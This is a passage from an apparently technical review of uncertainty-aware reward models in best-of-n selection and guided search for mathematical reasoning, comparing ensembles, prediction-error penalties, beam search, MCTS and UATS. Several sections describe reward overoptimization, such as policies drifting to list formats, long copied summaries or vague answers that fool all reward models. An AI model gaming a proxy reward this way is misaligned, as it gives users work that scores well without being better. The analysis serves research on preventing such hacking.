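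InferenceTimePessimism gives two answers with the same score the same chance of selection, while this rule can favor the one whose score is less uncertain. The penalty is meant for choosing a final answer. A search that can still examine candidates further may do better by preferring those with uncertain scores.

### The case for a penalty

The argument for pessimistic selection has four premises:

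1. In a large pool, selection favors candidates that the reward model overrates.
2. Overrated candidates tend to be unlike the reward model's training data.
3. The uncertainty estimate is higher for such candidates.
4. The penalty pushes down few good candidates.

The winner's curse predicts that selecting from a large pool favors overrated candidates, and Khattar and colleagues confirmed this in robot control. But Gui and colleagues found few current reward models that made answers worse as n increased, so there may be little harm for an uncertainty penalty to prevent.

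Even without a decline, a penalty can still help if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the candidates' true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and u is the standard deviation of the error in each score. A candidate with score s then has an expected true reward of s/(1 + u²). For A, with a score of 2.0 and u = 1.5, this is 2.0/3.25, or 0.62. For B, with a score of 1.6 and u = 0.3, it is 1.6/1.09, or 1.47. B is therefore the better choice on average, even for a user who does not mind risk.

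This reasoning assumes that the reward model's scores don't already account for its uncertainty. If 2.0 and 1.6 were the best estimates of true reward given all the evidence, any penalty large enough to stop A from being chosen would lower the expected reward.

Losing correct candidates to the penalty does more harm when the pool contains few of them. In the earlier example, where 5% of candidates are correct, removing 90% of the overrated answers raised best-of-64 accuracy from 28% to 85%. If the penalty also removes half of the correct answers, accuracy is still 71%. If it removes 90% of the correct answers too, accuracy is 24%, slightly worse than with no penalty. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where correct answers are rare and may look unusual.

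It is less clear whether the estimates identify overrated candidates. *RewardUQ* found diminishing returns from larger reward models and attributes them to the larger models' greater overconfidence. The study deliberately did not examine how the estimates perform in use, so evidence on selection has to come from other work.

### Ensembles in best-of-n

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. In the example below, five reward models score answer C at 3.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and answer D at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

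| Rule | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.88 | C |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.90 | D |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.80 | D |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.50 | 0.88 | D |

One model's high score is enough to make C win when answers are ranked by their mean score. Ranking them by their lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer, and there is no λ to tune. But a single model can also make a good answer lose by underrating it.

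The experiment used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, the base model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main proxy models had 44 million. The researchers trained the five members of each ensemble on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. They also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels reversed, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Each of 1,000 prompts had a pool of up to 12,500 answers.

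With correct labels, all three rules avoided overoptimization and ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single model. With reversed labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but using the mean led to overoptimization, while using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not. The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on preferences has no natural zero. The shape of the curves is better evidence, and it suggests that averaging is enough when the labels are clean and that the penalty adds protection when they are noisy.

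Setting λ to 0.5 worked best, but many other values gave similar results. Adding a fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth helped little.

Coste and colleagues also used the rules in reinforcement learning and measured how the reward models' disagreement changed during training. When the base model learned to maximize the mean score, the variance between reward models rose to about 2.5 to 3 times its starting value. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. Maximizing the mean therefore led the base model toward answers on which the reward models disagreed, as the argument for a penalty assumes. The variance penalty alone did not stop overoptimization, but adding a small KL penalty did.

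### Averaging or penalizing

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they often gave the highest score to different answers. In Reddit post summarization, two 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the best of 64 summaries only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining seed.

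Much of a winning summary's advantage was therefore specific to the model that chose it. At n = 64, summaries chosen by the 3-billion-parameter models scored 2.21 points higher than unselected ones when the same models did the scoring. When models with a different pretraining seed scored them, the improvement was 1.68 points, about a quarter less. Disagreement between models can reveal errors of this kind.

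The researchers then compared ways to combine five reward models with different pretraining. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the base model.

| Rule, 3-billion-parameter reward models | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
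| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The ensemble helps, but the plain mean does best on both tasks. Across the two tasks, three model sizes and two kinds of ensemble, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the win rate in 3 of 12 comparisons. All three gains were on summaries with the smaller models, and the largest was one percentage point. The penalty lowered the win rate in the other nine comparisons, by up to 1.9 points.

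The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it could share their errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models.

Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the conflict with Coste and colleagues' results. Eisenstein and colleagues tested at most 64 candidates, whereas Coste and colleagues found that a variance penalty helped when they used up to 12,500 candidates, tiny reward models and deliberately corrupted labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also fixed the penalty at one standard deviation, and a smaller one might have done less harm. Still, at the pool sizes most systems use, their results favor averaging several reward models over penalizing disagreement among them.

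Some errors survived both averaging and penalties because every reward model in the ensemble made them. These errors were clearest in reinforcement learning, which moved further from the base model than selection did. When the researchers trained a dialogue model against an ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward models instead measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so all the reward models scored it highly.

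In each case, the reward models had learned the same weak pattern from the data and applied it far beyond the range where it held. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can give good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. They expect the same weakness in other estimators that don't measure distance from the training data, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

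### A penalty without averaging

In an ensemble, the mean and the penalty both depend on having several models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, avoided this problem by using a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty from one reward model. They trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones, then applied the Laplace approximation to the added weights. This left the proxy score unchanged, so any change in selection came from the penalty.

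The setup closely followed that of Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter proxy model and 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When answers were chosen by the unpenalized score, their gold reward fell at large n. Subtracting the standard deviation or the variance from the score gave considerably better results, and the variance may have worked slightly better. The gap between penalized and unpenalized proxy scores also widened as n grew, so the answers chosen from larger pools had more uncertain scores.

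An ensemble without any penalty also did much better than a single model, and applying the Bayesian penalty to each member improved it further. That penalty uses each model's estimated uncertainty rather than the disagreement between models, so it may add information that the disagreement lacks.

This replication is useful but not fully independent, because Thomas Coste worked on both studies and both used a small proxy model, the same family of base models and the same gold model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) extended the ensemble result to OPT, another model family, with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters. It replaced three full reward models with one model that had three output heads, which also reduced overoptimization. The test used reinforcement learning, so it supports the general idea but does not show how the heads would perform in best-of-n.

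### Caution: prediction error as the penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* measures how unusual an answer is without comparing reward models. In reinforcement learning, curiosity methods reward an agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, because a large error suggests that the situation is new. Caution instead uses the prediction error to penalize unusual answers.

The method works as follows:

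1. Take a trained reward model and freeze its weights. For each question and answer, record the internal features at one of its layers.
2. Sample ordinary answers from the base model and train a second, smaller network to predict those features.
3. For each new candidate, calculate the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. This is u.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of s − λu.

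If the actual features of a familiar answer are (1.0, 0.0) and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1), the penalty is 0.02. If an unusual answer has features (−0.5, 1.2) and the network predicts (0.6, 0.3), the penalty is 2.02. Training needs no correctness labels, and scoring a candidate takes roughly as much computation as running the reward model once more.

The error measures how far an answer is from the base model's ordinary answers, which stand in for the reward model's training data. Because these answers can differ from that data, a mistake that the base model often makes will produce a small error and so a small penalty, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

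The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model. OASST was the weakest reward model in Huang and colleagues' tests of InferenceTimePessimism, so there was a lot of room for improvement. They trained the prediction network on up to 5,000 examples from the GSM8K training set and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks not limited to mathematics. "Penalty only" in the table means choosing the candidate with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the proxy score.

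| Selection rule | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Score and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. That is only 1.8 points above ordinary best-of-n at its best n, though the gain is 3.3 points if caution also uses its best n. Caution therefore improved on well-tuned best-of-n, unlike InferenceTimePessimism. The paper describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, but its reported figures show a fall of 1.5 points from the peak to n = 512.

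At n = 512, the penalty alone achieved most of the improvement, reaching 80.3%, and adding the proxy score gained another 0.8 points. Choosing a typical answer was a good strategy on this task even without the proxy score.

### Which features, and how strong a penalty

The researchers also replaced the reward model's features with those of a network with random weights, as some curiosity methods do. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512.

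| Weight of the penalty | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Random features reduced the decline by at most 3.7 points, and their best accuracy across all values of n never exceeded that of the proxy score alone, regardless of the weight. Features from the reward model worked much better, probably because they represent aspects of an answer that affect its score.

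The paper uses λ for both the weight in this comparison and the multiplier in the formula s − λu, but they are on different scales. A weight of 1 in the comparison removes the proxy score's influence, whereas λ = 1 in the formula would give the score and the penalty equal influence, since the researchers rescaled both to a variance of 1. The experiment evidently used the mixture (1 − w)s − wu, where w is the weight. This ranks candidates in the same order as the formula with λ = w/(1 − w), so the best weight, 0.8, corresponds to λ = 4.

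The paper also gives two values for its standard setting, 0.2 in the description and 0.8 in the list of settings. Only 0.8 fits the main result of about 81%, because a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5%. Applying the formula with λ = 0.2 would make the penalty one twentieth as strong as the one that worked best.

### What the theorem assumes

The paper includes a proof that caution can beat best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each candidate is a vector y drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is a linear function of the part of y inside a subspace V. The proxy score equals the true reward plus a linear function of the part outside V, which is unrelated to quality.

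Let ρ be the variance of this irrelevant part of the score divided by the variance of the true reward. On average, best-of-n obtains a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ) of the true reward that a perfect selector would obtain. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 71% for every n.

The proof bases the penalty on a target network with random weights and a prediction network that starts from different random weights. Training examples come only from V, so training makes the two networks' outputs match inside V but leaves the prediction network's weights for all other directions unchanged. The prediction network's error is therefore roughly proportional to a candidate's distance from V. If λ is large enough, subtracting λ times this distance cancels any advantage that the irrelevant part of the score could give.

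The average loss from pessimistic selection then stays below a fixed limit compared with a perfect selector, whose reward grows with the square root of log n. As n increases, pessimistic selection approaches 100% of that reward, while best-of-n stays at 71%. The paper proves similar results for linear networks and for networks with one hidden layer.

In the theorem, best-of-n keeps improving, though more slowly than it could, so the proof does not cover the rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K. The proof also uses a random target network, the version that did poorly in the experiments.

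The training data differ too. In the theorem, the prediction network is trained only on examples from V, while candidates can lie anywhere. In the GSM8K experiment, the training examples and the candidates were both ordinary samples from the same base model. If the theorem's training examples and candidates also came from the same source, the prediction network would learn to match the target in every direction that candidates can vary, and the penalty would disappear.

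The practical method therefore depends on an imperfect prediction network, because a network that also predicts features well on unusual answers cannot distinguish them from ordinary ones. The experiments support this. Networks with a simplified design had prediction losses of 0.24 to 0.28 and reached 81.3% to 82.2% on GSM8K at n = 512. More complex networks had about half the loss, 0.127, but reached only 78.4% to 80.2%. Developers therefore cannot rely on the lowest prediction loss to choose a network, and they may need correctness labels to tell which one selects best.

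### Familiar answers and familiar formats

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing answers by the penalty alone was more accurate than combining it with the proxy score. At n = 512 on BIG-Bench Hard, adding the proxy score cut accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. The researchers attribute this to the reward model scoring answers poorly when problems are far harder than those in its training data. Giving the proxy score less weight might have helped.

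The absolute accuracies were also low. The best result on MATH-500 was 13.6%, whereas a model with only 1 billion parameters reached 45% on a MATH test using self-consistency in the earlier study of how sampling can hurt. The test conditions differed, but a gap this large suggests that some answers may have been marked wrong for reasons other than faulty mathematics, such as a missing final answer or the 1,024-token limit.

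Format may explain part of the gain. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction for the base model to write its final number after four hash signs. In the paper's main example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was a long solution with an error and no hash signs. With caution, it fell to 996th place. For another question, the top choice with caution was a short, correct answer that included the hash signs. The reward model alone had ranked it 976th.

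The paper shows three wrong answers that the reward model favored and three correct ones that the penalty favored. Only the three correct answers have the format marker, so the examples cannot show whether the penalty responded to the reasoning or to the format. The researchers note that on easier problems most answers contain the correct number but some do not follow the required format, and that the penalty alone would at least filter out the misformatted ones.

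Preferring answers in the required format is useful when a program has to read them, but it doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. A simple rule could discard every candidate without the marker and apply best-of-n to the rest. The paper reports that caution resists reward hacking better than InferenceTimePessimism, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, but it does not compare caution with a format filter. Adding that comparison, and grading answers by their final number whether or not they have the marker, would show how much of the 9.6-point gain at n = 512 comes from avoiding overrated reasoning.

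## Using uncertainty to steer a search through partial solutions

Best-of-n finishes every candidate before it uses a score. A guided search scores partial solutions with a PRM and continues only the promising ones, so it can avoid generating eight more steps after a solution goes wrong in its second. But the PRM then influences many decisions per problem instead of one, and unfinished solutions are harder to judge than finished ones. Uncertainty estimates could improve these decisions, although it isn't obvious whether a search should avoid uncertain partial solutions or examine them more closely.

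### Beam search and tree search

The simplest guided search is step-level beam search:

1. Sample K possible first steps from the base model.
2. Score each with the PRM and keep the b highest.
3. Sample K/b possible next steps from each survivor, which again gives K partial solutions.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the b surviving solutions are complete.

With K = 32 and b = 4, the search keeps four of the 32 partial solutions at every step and samples eight continuations of each of those four. With b = 1, the method is called greedy search.

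Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has discarded, so it also loses every complete solution that could have come from it. The search fails once it has discarded every partial solution from which the base model can still reach the correct answer. If it has a 95% chance of keeping at least one such partial solution at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of still having one after ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%.

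Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) never permanently discards a partial solution. It stores partial solutions as nodes in a tree and starts each round at the question. It follows branches with high values or few visits to the edge of the tree, adds new next steps there, and has the base model finish a solution. That solution's score then updates the average value of every node on the path. A branch with a poor first score can therefore recover, but the method generates far more text.

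### An early lead that disappears

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH-500, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as base models. They tested two kinds of verifier, a PRM that judged whether each step was correct and an outcome value model that learned from final answers to estimate the chance that a partial solution would end correctly. They increased the beam size b from 1 to 32, sampled eight continuations of each surviving partial solution, and measured coverage as the pass rate.

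On GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling with one finished solution. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and was about 5 points lower at 32. On MATH-500, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 5 problems are the hardest in MATH. For the last row, the researchers trained the models only on Levels 1 to 4.

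| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favors guided search because it counts finished solutions rather than computation. The search samples eight versions of every step, so finishing one solution takes roughly as much text as generating eight complete solutions. Comparing it with best-of-8 would be a fairer test of its early lead. At 32 finished solutions, the search has generated about eight times as much text as repeated sampling and still covers fewer problems.

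The loss of coverage matters most for tasks such as formal proof, where an exact checker can pick out a correct solution if there is one.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches with b = 8 and K = 64 that used the outcome value model. They had the base model finish each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and counted it as usable if any attempt was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the pool contained at least one usable partial solution at some step, but the verifier ranked every usable one too low to be kept. Sampling more first steps, up to 256, barely improved the verifier's chance of keeping a usable one and sometimes reduced it. These mistakes were most common when few partial solutions were usable, which is when search would help most.

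Yu and colleagues got better results by relying less on the verifier's ranking. They drew the eight survivors at random, with odds that rose with their scores, as soft best-of-n does for finished answers. At a temperature of 10, this raised the share of selection stages that kept a usable partial solution by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on the untrained Level 5 problems. That temperature makes the choice almost uniform. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best partial solution is at most 1.11 times as likely to survive as the worst. The almost random choice did better probably because the eight highest-scoring partial solutions often share a mistake. However, the measure favors variety, since one usable survivor is enough for a stage to count as a success.

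They also had the base model finish each partial solution once and scored the result with the same verifier. On MATH, using this score alone improved selection by 1.7 points, but weighting it equally with the partial solution's score made selection 0.8 points worse. The verifier was evidently better at judging complete solutions than partial ones.

### Tree search against best-of-n

The results are less dramatic when measured by final accuracy. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to AIME 2025. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the PRM was the same developer's matching 7-billion-parameter model.

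| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Self-consistency, 8 answers | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 next steps at a time | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Beam search, b = 4, 6 next steps each | 71.9% | 210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

No search method beat best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse, but beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS 11 times as many. At least one of the eight sampled answers was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the PRM failed to select many correct solutions that the base model had generated. Best-first search, which always continues the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a finished answer only 53% of the time.

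MCTS has a lower average than best-of-8 only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. So MCTS may choose slightly better answers on most of these problems, but hardly enough to justify the extra computation.

The correlation between the PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem sets other than GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the PRM's training problems. The weaker correlation at earlier steps matters less for MCTS because it uses only the scores of finished solutions.

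Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that samples next steps until the expected improvement in the best score falls below a set threshold. This accounts for uncertainty about what the next sample will score but treats every existing score as correct, so finding the highest-scoring step is of little use when scores predict success poorly. The search's accuracy was 70.5% to 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8.

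These results come from one base model and one PRM, but the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) also identifies the amount of computation required and reward quality as the main obstacles. It reports a persistent gap between searches with learned PRMs and searches with perfect verifiers.

A search can also get worse with more computation because it settles on a few branches too early, even if its scores are no less reliable than before. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) used a form of MCTS based on AlphaZero, the game-playing program, in which a value network scores unfinished solutions. With Llama2-7B on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56.7% at a medium budget to 53.6% at a large one, as the search kept returning to a few branches and neglected the rest. The researchers then replaced the rule for choosing a first step with one that includes Sequential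 Halving, which spreads the budget over rounds and drops the weaker half of the options after each. With 24 simulations and eight options, it spends one simulation on each option, then two on each of the best four, and then four on each of the best two. Accuracy at the large budget rose to 58.4% with the same value network.

### When doubt should count in favor

A system making a final choice between two answers has reason to prefer the one with the more reliable score, because the choice produces no further information. During a search, the system can still gather more information before it commits to an answer.

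Suppose partial solution A has a known 60% chance of leading to a correct answer, while B's chance is equally likely to be 20% or 90%, for an average of 55%. A is the better choice if the search has to pick one immediately. But if the search can first find out which chance B has, it can take B when the chance is 90% and A otherwise, which raises the average success rate from 60% to 75%. Examining B is therefore useful even though B has the lower average.

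This benefit depends on whether the answer could change the decision. If B's chance were either 20% or 55%, A would be the better choice in both cases, and examining B would waste computation. A search therefore has reason to look first at partial solutions whose best plausible value is higher than the leader's. The usual rule ranks them by an upper confidence bound,

s + cu,

where s is the score, u is its uncertainty and c sets the strength of the bonus. Pessimistic selection has the opposite sign, s − λu.

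Optimism also works only if the extra computation reveals something about the true chance of success. Statisticians developed upper confidence bounds for problems in which each trial returns a real reward, so trying an overrated option soon lowers its estimate. In a guided search, the feedback usually comes from the same PRM that produced the doubtful score. Scoring the same text again with dropout makes the average score more precise, but it cannot remove an error that all the passes share. Without new information, a bonus for uncertainty favors unfamiliar text, where inflated scores are most likely.

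Continuing a partial solution produces better evidence than scoring it again. A later step may expose a contradiction, and the PRM judges a nearly finished solution more reliably. Continuations also show whether this base model can complete the argument. Repeated scoring cannot answer that question, which Qiao and colleagues treat separately from the PRM's error. The strongest evidence comes from an exact checker, which determines whether a completed attempt is right.

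The BetaPRM system of Li and colleagues uses both signs. It ranks complete candidates by the average of μ − λσ over their steps, where μ is the predicted chance of success and σ its uncertainty. If the leader is not clearly ahead, the system looks for a rival to improve and picks the one with the highest value of

S + cU,

where S is the penalized score just described and U is the average of σ over the steps. Since S already contains the penalty, S + cU equals the average of μ plus (c − λ)U. Uncertainty thus counts in a rival's favor only if c is larger than λ.

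The system then finds the earliest step in the rival solution at which μ minus a multiple of σ falls below a set threshold. It keeps the text before that step and samples new continuations from there. If no step falls below the threshold, it restarts at the most uncertain one. The search can therefore use a pessimistic estimate to locate the faulty step even if it used an optimistic one to choose which solution to repair.

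### Thompson sampling

An upper confidence bound needs a value for c, and it gives the same ranking every time. Thompson sampling, an older method for the same kind of problem, instead draws one value at random from each option's distribution and takes the option with the highest draw.

Suppose partial solution A has an estimated value of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and B has 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If both distributions are normal, B gets the higher draw 31% of the time. If B's standard deviation were also 0.05, this would fall to 8%. The search therefore keeps an uncertain partial solution in proportion to the probability that it is the best, and almost always drops a clearly inferior one.

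Group Thompson Sampling adapts this idea to searches that keep several partial solutions at once. It uses an uncertainty-aware value model, which gives each partial solution a distribution of scores instead of a single score. With 16 samples on GSM8K, this search found at least one correct solution for 90.5% of problems, compared with 85.8% for conventional value-guided search.

The two figures do not show how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimates. Yu and colleagues found that random selection kept more usable partial solutions even though its odds depended only on the scores. Measuring the value of the estimates would require comparing Thompson sampling with an equally random method that ignores them.

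### Scoring doubtful steps again

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, instead spend extra scoring passes on partial solutions that are both uncertain and promising. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search or UATS, has a version with fixed settings that works as follows at each step t:

1. Score every partial solution seven times with dropout switched on. Record the average r̄ and the variance of the scores.
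2. Label a partial solution uncertain if its variance is above a threshold τ.
3. Give each uncertain one an optimistic score, r̄ + 0.3·√(2 ln t / 7). It qualifies for more scoring if this is at least the best average among the reliable ones minus 0.04.
4. Divide B extra scoring passes among those that qualify, in proportion to e^(optimistic score/0.5), and recalculate their averages.
5. Divide C continuations among all the partial solutions, in proportion to e^(r̄/0.2).

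The paper defines the threshold as a limit on the standard deviation, but the value of 0.003 only makes sense as a limit on the variance. The paper's example of a reliable step has a variance of 0.001, which is a standard deviation of 0.032 and so would exceed the threshold.

The table shows one step with t = 5, B = 20 and C = 16. The first averages and variances of P and Q come from a real search in the paper, in which P contained a calculation error and Q was correct. The other numbers are invented.

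| Partial solution | First average | Variance | Extra passes | New average | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85 | 0.032 | 12 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Q | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.76 | 6 |
| R | 0.65 | 0.020 | 8 | 0.68 | 4 |
| S | 0.40 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

At t = 5 the bonus is 0.20. R reaches 0.85 and qualifies, but S reaches only 0.60, below the required 0.72. The extra passes then lower P's average, and Q gets the most continuations.

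That outcome depends on P's average falling. The formulas don't subtract points for uncertainty, so if P's average had stayed at 0.85 after the extra passes, the faulty P would have received seven continuations and Q five. The method can correct a score that was too high by chance in the first seven passes, but not one that is too high because the PRM overrates P on average.

Scoring takes much less time than writing. On the researchers' hardware, generating a 56-token step took 571 milliseconds and a scoring pass took 32, so they counted 18 passes as one generated step. Seven passes therefore take about 40% as long as writing the step. The researchers gave every method they compared the same total budget.

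A second version of UATS replaces the fixed settings with a small neural network called the controller. At each step, it receives the mean, maximum and variance of the scores, the mean and maximum uncertainty, the depth of the search and the remaining budget. It outputs six numbers: two scaling factors for the scoring and continuation budgets, the two thresholds, and the two temperatures in the exponential formulas. It first learns to imitate the fixed settings, then improves by reinforcement learning on MATH training problems. Its reward depends far more on accuracy than on saving budget: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.05 times the share of the budget used.

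### How much the uncertainty contributes

Song and colleagues tested every pairing of five base models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) and three PRMs, with 4 to 256 candidate paths. The table shows averages over all 15 pairs and all numbers of paths. REBASE divides continuations by a single PRM score, and DORA spreads them over different lines of reasoning.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
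| Best-of-n | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| REBASE | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS, learned controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives the controller an average of 73.73% on MATH-500, but the 15 results in its appendix average 72.4%. Its lead over DORA is therefore 3.6 points rather than the stated 4.9. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, its 3.8-point lead is about one more problem solved.

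Whether ordinary beam search beat best-of-n depended largely on the PRM. On MATH-500, beam search did worse than best-of-n for four of the five base models with Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, but better in eight of ten cases with the other two PRMs. One exception was Qwen2.5-7B with the Qwen PRM, a pairing similar to the one in which Cinquin and colleagues found no benefit from search.

Removing uncertainty from the fixed-settings version of UATS lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1, 4.3 and 6.8 points in the three pairs of base model and PRM tested. The largest drop came from a Llama base model with the Math-Shepherd PRM, two models trained quite differently. In each pair, the drop was more than half of UATS's lead over beam search.

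But the reduced version also scored each partial solution only once, so it lost the averaging over seven passes as well as the uncertainty label and the extra scoring. For finished answers, Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging alone usually did better than penalizing disagreement. The missing comparison is a search that divides the same number of dropout passes equally among all partial solutions and uses only their averages. If that search performed as well, the gain would come from smoother scores rather than from knowing which scores were uncertain.

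The case for the learned controller is even weaker. Song and colleagues compared six network sizes for it on MATH-500 itself, using Qwen2.5-7B and the Math-Shepherd PRM. Accuracy ranged from 84.73% to 86.54%, and the main results use the highest figure. The fixed settings reached 84.67% with the same model and PRM, so a different network size could have eliminated almost all of the controller's benefit.

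### What the proof assumes

Song and colleagues support their method with two propositions. The first concerns a search that always follows the highest single score. At each of T steps, there is a chance ε that the pool contains an out-of-distribution partial solution. When it does, the search chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and each wrong choice lowers the final chance of success by at least Δ. The total loss is then at least

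T · ε · ρ · Δ.

With T = 10, ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the loss is 10 percentage points, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The second proposition concerns a search that scores each partial solution K_t times at step t and follows the highest value of

r̄ + √(2 ln t / K_t).

Apart from a constant, the loss is at most 2ε times the sum of √(2 ln t / K_t) over the T steps. If K_t grows in proportion to t, this sum grows about as fast as √(T ln T), which is slower than T. The paper concludes that accounting for uncertainty limits the damage from unfamiliar text.

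The bonus cannot be responsible for this improvement. At a given step, t and K_t are the same for every partial solution, so the bonus is the same for all of them and does not change their order. If two partial solutions have averages of 0.76 and 0.70 and the bonus is 0.68, their totals are 1.44 and 1.38. The search in the second proposition therefore makes the same choices as one that ranks by the average alone. A bonus that depended on each partial solution's variance could change the order, but the proof doesn't use one.

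In the practical method, every partial solution has also had the same number of passes, seven, when the method calculates the optimistic scores. The bonus is therefore equal for all of them and cancels when the method divides up the extra scoring passes. It affects only which uncertain partial solutions qualify, because the method compares their optimistic scores with plain averages. At the fifth step, the bonus widens the margin for qualifying from 0.04 to 0.24, whether a partial solution is slightly or very uncertain.

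The improvement in the second proposition depends on the assumption that the PRM's score, averaged over all its possible versions, equals the true reward. Averaging over more passes then brings the score ever closer to the true reward. This assumption excludes the shared errors that Afrin and Shihab studied. The first proposition does not make this assumption, so the two propositions do not compare the searches under the same conditions.

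Even if the assumption held, the guarantee would be too loose to tell us much about solutions of ordinary length. With K_t = t, T = 10 and ε = 0.2, the bound allows the probability of success to fall by 2.8, but a probability can fall by at most 1. The practical method also starts every step with seven passes, whereas the proof requires the number of passes to grow.

### A second system with the same name

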